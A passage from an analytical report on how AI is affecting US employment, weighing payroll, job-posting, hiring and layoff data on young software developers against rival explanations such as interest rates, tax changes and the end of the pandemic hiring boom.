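Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) now lead with the 19% figure because it requires no modeling choices. That is a fair reason, but their headline figure no longer excludes company-wide shocks. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they acknowledged that the within-company estimates had become more sensitive to modeling choices, which they said raised legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI had caused.

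### Why the young might be hit first

The paper's main explanation is that AI can substitute for what new graduates know. It distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A new developer knows programming languages and standard algorithms, which language models have learned from the same kind of text. An experienced developer may also know things nobody wrote down, such as why an old payment system fails at the end of the month.

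To test this, they had a language model rate how much each of more than 7,000 job titles relies on codified and tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant once they adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, so it may only show that young graduates are struggling in general.

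The data on how people use Claude are better evidence. They separate automation, where people hand a task to the model, from complementary use, where they work on it together. For 22-to-25-year-olds, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's automation score is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The difference falls to about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and is smaller still for older groups. Complementary use has no clear relationship with young people's employment and a small positive one with employment of people over 40. There is no obvious reason why an ordinary hiring slump would follow these patterns of Claude use.

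Most of the adjustment has come through hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their employers has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, while the two groups' hiring rates have diverged. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study by Hyman and others that found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers exposed to AI.

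The number of developers aged 22 to 25 can fall quickly without any dismissals, because they keep turning 26. About nine in ten of the people who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out had turned 26 by June 2026. Suppose a company employs 40 developers aged 22 to 25, and each year ten of them turn 26 and it hires ten 22-year-olds. If it starts hiring eight a year instead and dismisses nobody, it will have 32 developers in that age group after four years. That is a fall of 20%, about the same as in the payroll records.

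Hiring less is also the easiest way for an employer to adjust. It avoids severance pay and bad publicity, and it saves the cost of training people who may soon leave for another company. A drop in hiring would not appear in Challenger's count.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Starting salaries for young people hired into exposed occupations have followed roughly the same path as those for other young hires. Employers rarely cut starting pay in the short run, so weak demand for young workers could reduce the number of job offers long before it lowered the salaries offered. The records cover only base pay, so they would also miss cuts to the bonuses and stock grants that are common in software jobs.

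### Testing the rival explanations

The paper tests several other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table shows how far employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth. One column uses companies with records since 2018, and the other uses a larger group with records since 2021.

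| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points, companies since 2018 | Gap in percentage points, companies since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates discourage hiring, and critics including Iscenko and Millet (2026) have suggested that they could explain the gap. As the table shows, adjusting for rates barely changes it. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates tend to be ones like construction, where exposure to AI is low. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied to the critics in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They accepted that rates affect overall employment but argued that they don't explain the disproportionate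 fall in entry-level hiring. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked.

The authors acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity to interest rates may miss how much software companies depended on low rates, because it comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses separate government data and estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment through mid-2025. Interest rates therefore probably explain some of the fall, but not most of it.

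Another possible explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. The gap in the paper falls from 19.3 points to 19.0 when all computer occupations are removed, and to 16.6 when technology companies are removed. Overhiring in technology therefore can't explain the wider pattern. But a test that leaves out developers can't show why employment of young developers fell.

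Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. They were roughly back where they had started by November 2022. A simple correction should have ended there, so the other 17 points need another explanation. This reasoning does not apply to young developers, because their employment was still at its peak in late 2022. Part of their 20% fall may be a return to normal after a boom.

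A tax change could also have discouraged companies from hiring developers. In 2022 an amendment to Section 174 of the tax code stopped companies from immediately deducting what they spend on research, including software development. Suppose a company earns $10 million and spends $8 million of it on developers. It used to owe tax on the remaining $2 million. Under the amended rule it owes tax on more than $2 million in the first year, although it still has only $2 million left.

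The paper's response is that the gap persists outside technology, which again doesn't settle the matter for developers. A better answer is that the rule applies to the pay of developers of all ages. It could have slowed hiring overall, and a slowdown hurts people looking for a first job most, but the rule gives companies no particular reason to keep adding older developers.

Companies may also have moved junior work abroad, where US payroll records don't cover it. The authors have no direct measure of offshoring, so they look at occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, since those are also hard to send overseas. They find slower growth in the more exposed of these occupations too, and conclude that offshoring and remote work are not the only causes. Developers can easily work from anywhere, so offshoring remains a plausible reason for some of the fall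 in their employment.

Remote work might also hurt young people, because they learn less when their colleagues aren't in the office. The economists Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and fewer junior hires. The Stanford researchers ran nearly the same calculation on ADP's records and found instead that AI exposure predicted the fall and remote work added little. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data, and neither dataset represents the whole economy.

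Both the 20% fall among young developers and the 19% shortfall start in late 2022. The Stanford research institute SIEPR calls this timing "somewhat surprising" because AI models were so limited then. Some employers may have slowed hiring because they expected better models, much as Block later cut jobs partly on a forecast. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab itself attributes the declines before 2024 mostly to causes other than AI, so both figures include more than a year in which AI was probably not the main cause.

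Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the gap more than any other adjustment. It cuts the gap by half in one group of companies and by more than two-thirds in the other, where the gap is no longer statistically significant. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as schooling they missed during the pandemic. But if AI is best at work people learn in college, the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect. The paper presents the adjusted and unadjusted figures as the two ends of a range. Education can't be the whole explanation, because even in occupations where few workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

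Differences between states fit the AI explanation but don't prove it. In the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their workforce, employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI fell about 19%, the sharpest decline of any group of states. Those states probably have more than their share of software companies, so a slump in the software industry could produce a similar pattern.

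### Evidence from outside ADP

The fall is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds between 2022 and 2024 grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In ADP's records, the gap over the same period was 13.2 points. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain a small part of the difference between the two sources.

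The two sources match closely in professional services, information and finance, where many developers work. The gap in those industries was 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in ADP's records. Most of the difference between them comes from education, health care and public administration, where the survey showed young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones.

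ADP's customers may also differ from other employers of developers. ADP Research reported that the United States had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the household survey, in which coding jobs grew by nearly 5% a year until ChatGPT's release. Large companies are overrepresented in ADP's data, and some of the missing jobs may have moved to smaller companies.

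Tucker's study for the Census Bureau, *You're (not) Hired*, provides the best independent support, using administrative records that link workers to their employers. In the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustments. The study attributes this mainly to fewer hires. The records don't include occupations, so they don't distinguish a young accountant from a young programmer at the same software company. Hiring also dropped immediately, which raises the same timing problem as the Stanford data.

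Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found a similar decline in entry-level employment using American résumés and job advertisements, and Anthropic's study found slower hiring of young people into exposed occupations.

*How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, a St. Louis Fed study by the economists Rodgers and Kassens, gives AI a smaller role. It compares several possible causes, including weak demand for labor and growing demand for AI skills. According to the trade publication Higher Ed Dive, demand for AI skills accounted for about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds. In the economists' account, employers expect more of new hires, which is different from AI doing the work new hires used to do.

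Humlum and Vestergaard, by contrast, found that AI had made almost no difference to the earnings or hours of entry-level workers in Denmark. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged this result in the November 2025 version of their paper. Employment rules and the use of AI differ between Denmark and the United States, so both results could be correct.

In the United States, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. Unemployment rates by occupation leave out graduates who never found a first job in the field, so this finding conflicts less with the Stanford results than it seems.

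The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes young graduates' difficulties largely to a low rate of hiring across the economy, and finds no large AI-related losses in high-tech industries. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. A hiring slowdown could look like an effect of AI because many jobs exposed to AI require a degree. People who want those jobs start looking at 22 or later, when companies are hiring less, while many people in less exposed jobs have been working since they were 18.

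The Stanford researchers reply that the gap also appears among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where this difference in starting age matters less. They also find that companies have cut hiring of young people in exposed occupations by more than was needed to keep the number of these workers steady, which companies have not done for other groups. So a general slowdown doesn't fully explain the pattern across exposed occupations as a whole. For young developers, who were at the center of the pandemic hiring boom, the records can't separate the effect of AI from the end of that boom.

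## Job postings for software workers since the 2025 low

US employers advertised about 28% more software development jobs on the job site Indeed in October 2026 than at the low in May 2025, but fewer than before the pandemic. The best available count of hiring was still falling in the year to April 2026.

### How Indeed counts job ads

Indeed measures the number of software development job ads relative to its level on February 1, 2020, which it sets at 100. A reading of 78.1 means there were 21.9% fewer ads than on that date, after seasonal adjustment.

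Employers advertise more at some times of year than at others, so Indeed estimates the usual seasonal pattern for each series from 2017–2019 data and removes it. If software ads in those years typically ran 5% below trend in December, Indeed would raise later December figures. The adjustment is less accurate if the seasonal pattern of hiring has changed since 2019. This affects comparisons between different months, such as May and October, but matters little when comparing the same month in two years. Software ads were up 14% in April 2026 from a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026).

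Indeed adopted this method in December 2022 and recalculated its older figures, so articles from before then may give different values for the same dates.

Employers often take an ad down and repost it under a new number. When Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab (2026), counts ads by seniority, it avoids counting these reposts twice by averaging the number of ads live each day over a month or quarter. An ad that runs for the first half of June and reappears under a new number for the second half counts once. Averaging can't remove copies that are live at the same time, such as one remote job that an employer advertises in five cities.

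### From 233.8 to 61.1 to 78.1

The peak, the low and the October figure below come from International Business Times, and the others from Indeed's daily series.

| Date | Software postings index | Compared with February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2020 | 100 | |
| 2022 peak | 233.8 | up 134% |
| February 7, 2025 | 66.0 | down 34% |
| May 2025 | 61.1 | down 39% |
| February 27, 2026 | 71.0 | down 29% |
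| May 1, 2026 | 72.1 | down 28% |
| October 2026 | 78.1 | down 22% |

The index fell 74% from its peak to its low. It has since risen by 17 points, about a tenth of what it lost. In October it was at a third of its peak and would have to rise another 28% to get back to 100. At the average pace since the low, about one point a month, that would take until the second half of 2028.

The peak in postings is a poor baseline for a normal market. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low* (2025) reports that software had the biggest boom and bust in vacancies of any occupation on Indeed. Early 2020 is a fairer comparison, although the software industry has grown since then and might now need more ads just to replace people who leave.

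Between late February 2025 and June 2026, software job postings rose almost 15% while all US job postings fell 7%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Software's share of all postings therefore grew by nearly a quarter.

Hiring Lab measures that rise from February 24, 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, and calls the timing a coincidence that "cannot be ignored." But software job postings kept falling for about three months after the release. In July 2025, two months after the low, Congress restored the immediate tax deduction for domestic software development, which made developers cheaper to employ. The timing of the rise fits the tax change at least as well as it fits the release of Claude Code.

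Hiring Lab also found that the occupations most exposed to AI lost the most job postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but gained the most in the final year of that period. Their decline began before ChatGPT's release. The recent gain counts against the idea that exposure to AI steadily destroys jobs, but it isn't strong evidence that AI creates them, because occupations that have fallen furthest often rebound most, whatever caused the fall.

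### Senior roles and AI skills

Indeed and its sister site Glassdoor published their joint outlook for 2027 in November 2026. They found that ads for senior roles had risen 19.2% since January 2025, while ads for entry-level and mid-level roles had each fallen about 4% (reported in Gioino, 2026, *Economic expansions don’t die of old age; they’re murdered*).

Those figures cover all occupations, so they don't show that software employers have turned away from beginners. Nearly 70% of software ads are for senior roles, compared with 14% of all ads. When software ads grow faster than other ads, the national count of senior ads rises, even if software employers want the same mix of experience as before.

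Hiring Lab describes the rebound in software ads as concentrated in senior roles, which it found made up 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. But senior roles also made up 69.3% of all software ads in the first quarter of 2026. Suppose software ads rose by 15% over the year, from 87 to 100. About nine of the 13 extra ads would be for senior roles and four for other roles. Senior ads would then have grown by about 15%, and other ads by about 14%.

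If Hiring Lab used the same definition of "senior" for both figures, ads for less experienced developers also recovered, almost as strongly as ads for senior ones. Most of the new ads were for senior roles because most software ads are for senior roles.

This does not show whether entry-level ads rose or fell, because the other ads include both entry-level and mid-level roles. Only 4.5% of software ads were entry-level in early 2026, so entry-level ads could have fallen while mid-level ads rose by more.

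The entry-level figure is also uncertain. Indeed uses software to sort ads by responsibilities and required training, and it counts a job as entry-level if it typically needs no more than a year of experience. Staff who checked a random sample of ads from all occupations agreed with the software about 95% of the time. The 5% error rate is larger than the entire entry-level share of ads for software jobs. Skillenai analyzed 20,867 US technology ads from March to May 2026 and put the entry-level and junior share for software engineers at 14.3%, according to CPA Practice Advisor. That is three times Indeed's figure, though different definitions probably explain much of the gap.

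Employers' preference for experience predates the rebound. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of technology ads rose by 9 percentage points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over one. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze* (2025) reports that more than three-quarters of senior and managerial technology titles had held up better since early 2020 than the ordinary versions of the same titles.

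Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the growth in software ads in the year to May 2026, and some of these were also senior roles. More than 47% of software ads mentioned AI somewhere in April 2026, while the share for all occupations was 7.2% by the autumn. A mention may mean that the job is to build AI systems, or only that the employer expects applicants to use a coding assistant.

### Two other counts of openings

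The job-tracking firm Extern counted about 174,000 live "software engineer" ads in October 2026, up 25% from about 139,000 in July. Indeed's index rose only 8% from the start of May to October. Extern's increase is so fast that it is hard to attribute to a change in demand. International Business Times gives only Extern's two totals, without seasonal adjustment or an explanation of how the firm handles duplicate ads. Extern may have found more ads because it searched more websites, and its count would also rise if employers renamed other jobs "software engineer".

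A third source, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), shows almost no recent growth. It uses data from TrueUp, which tracks openings worldwide at more than 9,000 technology companies. Open engineering roles at these companies grew 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, and there were fewer in November than in March.

Indeed's index covers US employers of every kind, so both sources could be right. Banks, manufacturers and hospitals may be advertising for developers while technology companies hold back. The gap could also come from technology companies' offices abroad.

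### Why more ads need not mean more hires

An index of live job ads rises when employers post more jobs or when jobs take longer to fill. If employers post 100 jobs a month and fill each one in a month, about 100 ads are live at any time. If filling a job starts to take two months, about 200 are live, even though employers are hiring no more people.

Some software jobs stay open for a long time. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes a manager at a late-stage start-up who had advertised two senior posts for months and found good candidates only through personal contacts. Others described receiving many unsuitable applications. These are anecdotes, but they show how a company can have many applicants for a senior developer job and still not fill it.

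Some ads are for jobs that never existed. A company may post one to collect résumés for later, or to test what salary people will accept. Counting ads can also understate the number of jobs, since a large employer may hire 20 developers through one ad.

Actual hiring looks much weaker than the postings. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers from May 2025 to April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the 2022 peak, and the number has fallen every year since that peak. Rachitsky took these figures from Live Data Technologies, which tracks the job changes of 124 million professionals. Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen 44% while hiring has fallen 17%. The two datasets aren't fully comparable, because the openings are worldwide and only at technology companies, but if they were, there would now be about 73% more openings for each hire than in January 2024.

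The hiring count probably misses many people, since 113,000 is less than 7% of the roughly 1.7 million software developers in federal employer data. It is more useful for tracking the trend in hiring than for measuring the total. It also ends in April 2026, before Indeed's index rose from 72 to 78, so hiring may have begun to recover since then.

Hiring can fall without companies wanting fewer developers in total. Gioino reports that the share of US workers who quit has dropped sharply since 2022, and an employer that loses fewer people has fewer to replace. For example, a company with 1,000 developers that grows by 5% a year hires 200 people if 15% of its developers leave each year, but 130 if 8% leave. Its hiring drops by 35% while its growth stays the same. This could explain why hiring is so weak while payroll records show growing employment among older developers.

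Beginners can be hired only when someone leaves or a team grows. Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) cites a report by the investment firm SignalFire that found 12 large technology companies hired about 65% fewer new graduates and other entry-level workers than in 2019. Twelve companies don't represent all employers of developers, but the drop is consistent with the fall in employment of developers aged 22 to 25. There is no sign yet in actual hiring that beginners have shared in a recovery.

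### How cheaper code could raise demand for developers

Cheaper software raises the demand for developers only if it makes enough new projects worth building.

Suppose a retailer has a long list of software it would like, and each project costs $100,000 in developers' pay. Only three projects are worth that much, so it spends $300,000. AI then halves the cost of each project to $50,000. If seven projects are now worthwhile, the retailer spends $350,000 and needs more developers. If only five are, it spends $250,000 and needs fewer.

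Federal forecasters expect enough demand for the number of developers to keep growing. Svenja Gudell, Indeed's chief economist, told a Fortune conference that the sectors most exposed to AI were seeing the fastest growth in demand for workers. But an increase in job ads after a 74% fall could have many causes, so it can't show that cheaper code is the reason.

A second argument is that people still have to design and review software, and more AI-written code gives them more to review. Laura Ullrich, Indeed's director of economic research, said the software engineer's job "looks a lot different now" but may not be disappearing.

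### What happened when programmers produced more

One software company's experience supports part of the second argument. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

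The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month. To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose about 12% at first and kept growing as developers gained experience, and it had doubled after about nine months of use. Longer working time explains at most a fifth of the gain. The code changes also became larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

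He and his colleagues regard the result as an upper bound for the industry because the company set no limit on spending on AI tools and was keen on them from the start. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The number of pull requests for each reviewer doubled too. Within months, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. So far, the company has managed without slowing down or adding reviewers to match, which weakens the claim that more AI-written code will create many reviewing jobs. Careless approval may still cause problems that take longer than a few months to appear.

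The gain was similar for junior and senior developers, so a company that looks only at pull requests has no reason to prefer experienced people. It might still prefer them for design or for judging AI-written code, which a count of pull requests doesn't measure.

Merged changes are also not finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked output through to release for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

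| Measure of output | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work that AI did not speed up as much. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means extra code is a poor substitute for people's time.

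A simplified version of their model has one stage, in which code (C) and human effort (H) start at 1 and matter equally:

Output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even with unlimited code, output reaches only 1.26, so an employer who wants much more finished software needs more human effort.

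Because releases rose less than commits, demand for software doesn't have to grow as much to keep developers employed. If output per developer had risen by 180%, as commits did, an employer would need only 36 of every 100 developers to produce the same amount, and demand would have to nearly triple to keep all 100 employed. With a 30% gain in releases, the employer needs 77, and demand has to grow by only 30%. Better models could close the gap between commits and releases by taking over more of the review and release work, and employers would then need fewer developers for the same output.

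The argument has the least support on customer demand. Demirer and colleagues found more new products since mid-2025 across four marketplaces for apps and other software, with a sharp increase in Apple's App Store and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new products in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share did not get even a modest audience. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people need longer to discover them.

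The four marketplaces leave out software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses. A bank replacing an old payment system may employ dozens of developers without releasing anything in an app store, so demand for such work could be growing without showing up in these figures.

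## Goldman Sachs's tracker and the wider labor market

Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, according to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The bank also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. Its economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs published both figures in December 2026 in the bank's AI Adoption Tracker, which covers the whole economy, not only software (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

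### Why Goldman's count is higher than Challenger's

Challenger counted 193,226 AI-cited cuts through October (its running total minus November), about 15,000 fewer than Goldman counted. Goldman has not published its method or named its data source, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*.

Much of Goldman's count probably comes from Challenger, since their figures are similar. Reuters' *Global Companies Cutting Jobs to Invest in AI* (2026) reports that Goldman said AI accounted for 7% of planned layoffs in January, the same share as in Challenger's report. Goldman's October figure was about 1,200, and Challenger's was 1,265. For April, Lichtenberg's *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (2026) gives Goldman's figure as 21,900, and Challenger's was 21,490.

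| Period | Challenger | Goldman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to April 2026 | 120,960 | 136,000 | about 15,000 |
| May to October 2026 | 72,266 | 72,000 | close to zero |
| Total | 193,226 | 208,000 | about 15,000 |

The whole gap had opened by the end of April 2026. If Goldman were finding extra layoffs in sources that Challenger doesn't use, the gap should have kept growing after that. More likely, Goldman counts some of the cuts that Challenger put under "technological update". Few cuts have gone into that category since 2025, so it would have stopped adding to the gap at about the time the gap stopped growing. But Goldman can't be counting the whole category, because its total would then be about 215,000.

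### Where Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs

Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Its economists find that industries using AI more have had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker payroll growth. They call the relationship statistically significant.

Fortune (2025) quoted Goldman economist Ronnie Walker as saying that AI exposure and labor market outcomes were still unrelated across the economy, although companies that discussed AI and their workforce together had cut job openings more sharply. By August 2026, Goldman had found employment below its historical trend in call centers, software publishing, management consulting and advertising, according to Benzinga's *Goldman Sachs Sounds New AI Jobs Alarm*. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quotes that study's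 description of the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers."

A comparison of industries can't show that AI caused the weakness. Computing and publishing companies use AI more than almost any others, but software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and would probably have grown slowly after 2022 even without AI.

Unemployment among young tech workers has risen and is now above the rate for tech workers overall, but the gap has not been stable. In 2025 Goldman Sachs reported that unemployment among tech workers aged 20 to 30 had risen by almost 3 percentage points. By its May 2026 tracker, the rate for young tech workers was back in line with the rest of the tech workforce, and by December it was higher again. Some of this movement may be noise if the figures come from the federal household survey, which has a small sample of young tech workers.

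Goldman also estimates AI's net effect on employment, including jobs that employers never created. In Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), the economist Elsie Peng scores occupations on how easily AI can replace workers and on how much it can help workers who are still needed. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, for example, but designers have to visit sites and deal with less predictable tasks. Peng estimates that AI lowered payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. The 16,000 is a net figure that includes a gain of about 9,000 jobs a month where AI helps workers, which implies a loss of about 25,000 a month where it replaces them.

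Peng thinks the true effect was smaller, because the model doesn't fully capture data-center construction or the extra spending from AI's productivity gains. Goldman's February estimate was 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month in the most exposed industries, and its tracker at the end of May put the net loss at 11,000. These estimates don't all cover the same things, and their spread suggests that none of them is very precise. Even 16,000 a month comes to only 192,000 a year, a little over 0.1% of US payroll jobs.

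This estimate is closer than the 208,000 to what most people want to know, because it accounts for hiring that didn't happen. But it depends much more on assumptions, above all about how occupations exposed to AI would have done without it.

### Why the construction jobs do not cancel out the layoffs

The counts of 208,000 layoffs and 319,000 construction jobs measure such different things that the difference between them, 111,000, is not a meaningful estimate of the net jobs AI has created.

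Goldman gets the 319,000 by comparing employment in the kinds of construction that data centers need with the broader construction trend since 2022. The trades include electrical contractors, heating and cooling specialists, and builders of utilities and commercial property. The figure is not a headcount of people working on data centers, since many of these electricians also wire hospitals and factories.

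Employment can also be above trend without having grown. Suppose these trades employed 1,000,000 people in 2022. If construction as a whole then grew by 5%, the trend would be 1,050,000, and employment of 1,150,000 would be 100,000 above it. If construction instead shrank by 10%, the trend would be 900,000, and the trades would be 100,000 above it if they still employed 1,000,000 people.

The layoff figure is a running total of announcements over three and a half years. It still includes a designer who lost her job in 2023 and found another a month later, and it includes vacant posts if Goldman counts announcements as Challenger does. It leaves out hiring freezes and unannounced attrition. The construction figure measures how far the current number of jobs exceeds the trend, so an electrician who worked on a data center in 2024 and has since left the trade doesn't add to it.

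The new jobs also go to different people. A laid-off copywriter can't easily become an electrician, and the new construction site may be a thousand miles away. Even if AI had created as many jobs as it destroyed, many of the people who lost theirs would be no better off.

Construction jobs also end when the project is finished. The American Edge Project, whose projections Lichtenberg cites, expects the data-center boom to create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only 697,000 permanent jobs running the sites. Goldman thinks the boost to economic growth from AI infrastructure spending could peak by early 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026).

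For now the construction figure is rising fast. It was 212,000 in the tracker at the end of May, when Goldman estimated growth at about 9,000 jobs a month. Six months later it was 319,000, an average increase of nearly 18,000 a month. Either building sped up a great deal or Goldman revised its estimate of the trend.

### AI-cited cuts as a share of all layoffs

US employers lay off or discharge about 1% of their employees each month. With roughly 160 million people on payrolls, that is 1.6 million a month, or 16 million from January through October 2026. The 121,401 job cuts that employers attributed to AI over the same months equal about 0.76% of that total.

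The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in January (*Job Openings and Labor Turnover*, 2026) and later put the June figure at 1.8 million. At an average of 1.7 million a month, the ratio would be 0.71%. Even in May, the record month for AI-cited cuts, those cuts equaled only a little over 2% of a typical month's layoffs.

This ratio compares announced cuts with actual dismissals, so it isn't really a share. Some of the cuts attributed to AI will never become dismissals, and some dismissals that AI caused were never announced. The 16 million also includes firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs, and the ratio would be higher without them.

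AI accounts for 20% of announced cuts but is equivalent to less than 1% of layoffs, because most layoffs never become an announcement that Challenger records. A restaurant that lets two waiters go, for example, doesn't put out a statement. All 617,189 cuts announced through October equal only about 4% of the layoffs in those months. There is no good reason to think restaurants and building contractors dismiss people because of AI as often as large technology companies do, so the 20% can't simply be applied to all 16 million layoffs, which would give more than 3 million caused by AI.

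Total layoffs are also too large and too variable to reveal an effect of this size. The monthly estimate rose by about 200,000 between January and June, which is more than all the cuts attributed to AI in ten months. A steady layoff rate therefore rules out a wave of AI layoffs, but not about 100,000 AI-related dismissals spread over a year.

### The job market in late 2026

US employers are hiring and laying off few people. *Job openings jump in AI-vulnerable fields* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in October they hired at a rate of 3.4% of employment and laid off 1%, the same as in September. New claims for unemployment insurance averaged 195,000 a week over the four weeks to November 7, which Goldman called the lowest level on record, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

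The labor market is good for people who already have jobs but poor for those looking for work. In September, about 1.94 million people, or 27.1% of the unemployed, had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, according to International Business Times' *U.S. Layoffs Are Near A 57-Year Low* (2026).

In November, payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, mostly because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people as some stopped looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labor force has shrunk by 1 million over the past year. The economist Carl Weinberg nevertheless reads the November jobs data as a sign of strength, because employers can't add many jobs when so few people are available to fill them.

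A fall of 6,000 jobs is tiny for a survey of this kind, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics described payrolls as "essentially unchanged", according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). The revisions matter more, because the bureau cut its estimate of September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

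AI does not appear to explain much of November's job losses. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Language models do little of what waiters and truck drivers do. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the hiring slowdown to high interest rates and inflation instead. The most visible AI effect in the report is a gain of 8,800 jobs among specialty contractors on nonresidential buildings, including data centers.

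Job openings rose in October in some of the office work that AI is supposed to threaten, by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Openings across the economy grew by 214,000, so they fell by 56,000 outside those two industries. One month of openings is weak evidence, and employers may not fill them, as the gap between software job ads and actual hiring shows. But the increase suggests that these employers haven't stopped looking for people.

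Stanford researchers also found mixed evidence earlier in the year. The *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 signs that AI might be transforming the economy. As of May, seven showed no evidence of a transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence.

### Goldman's case that the layoffs are waiting for a recession

Goldman's economists agree that the wave of AI layoffs many people feared in 2026 did not come, but they think it is delayed. In their outlook for 2027, they expect low hiring and low firing to last one more year before AI begins to displace more workers.

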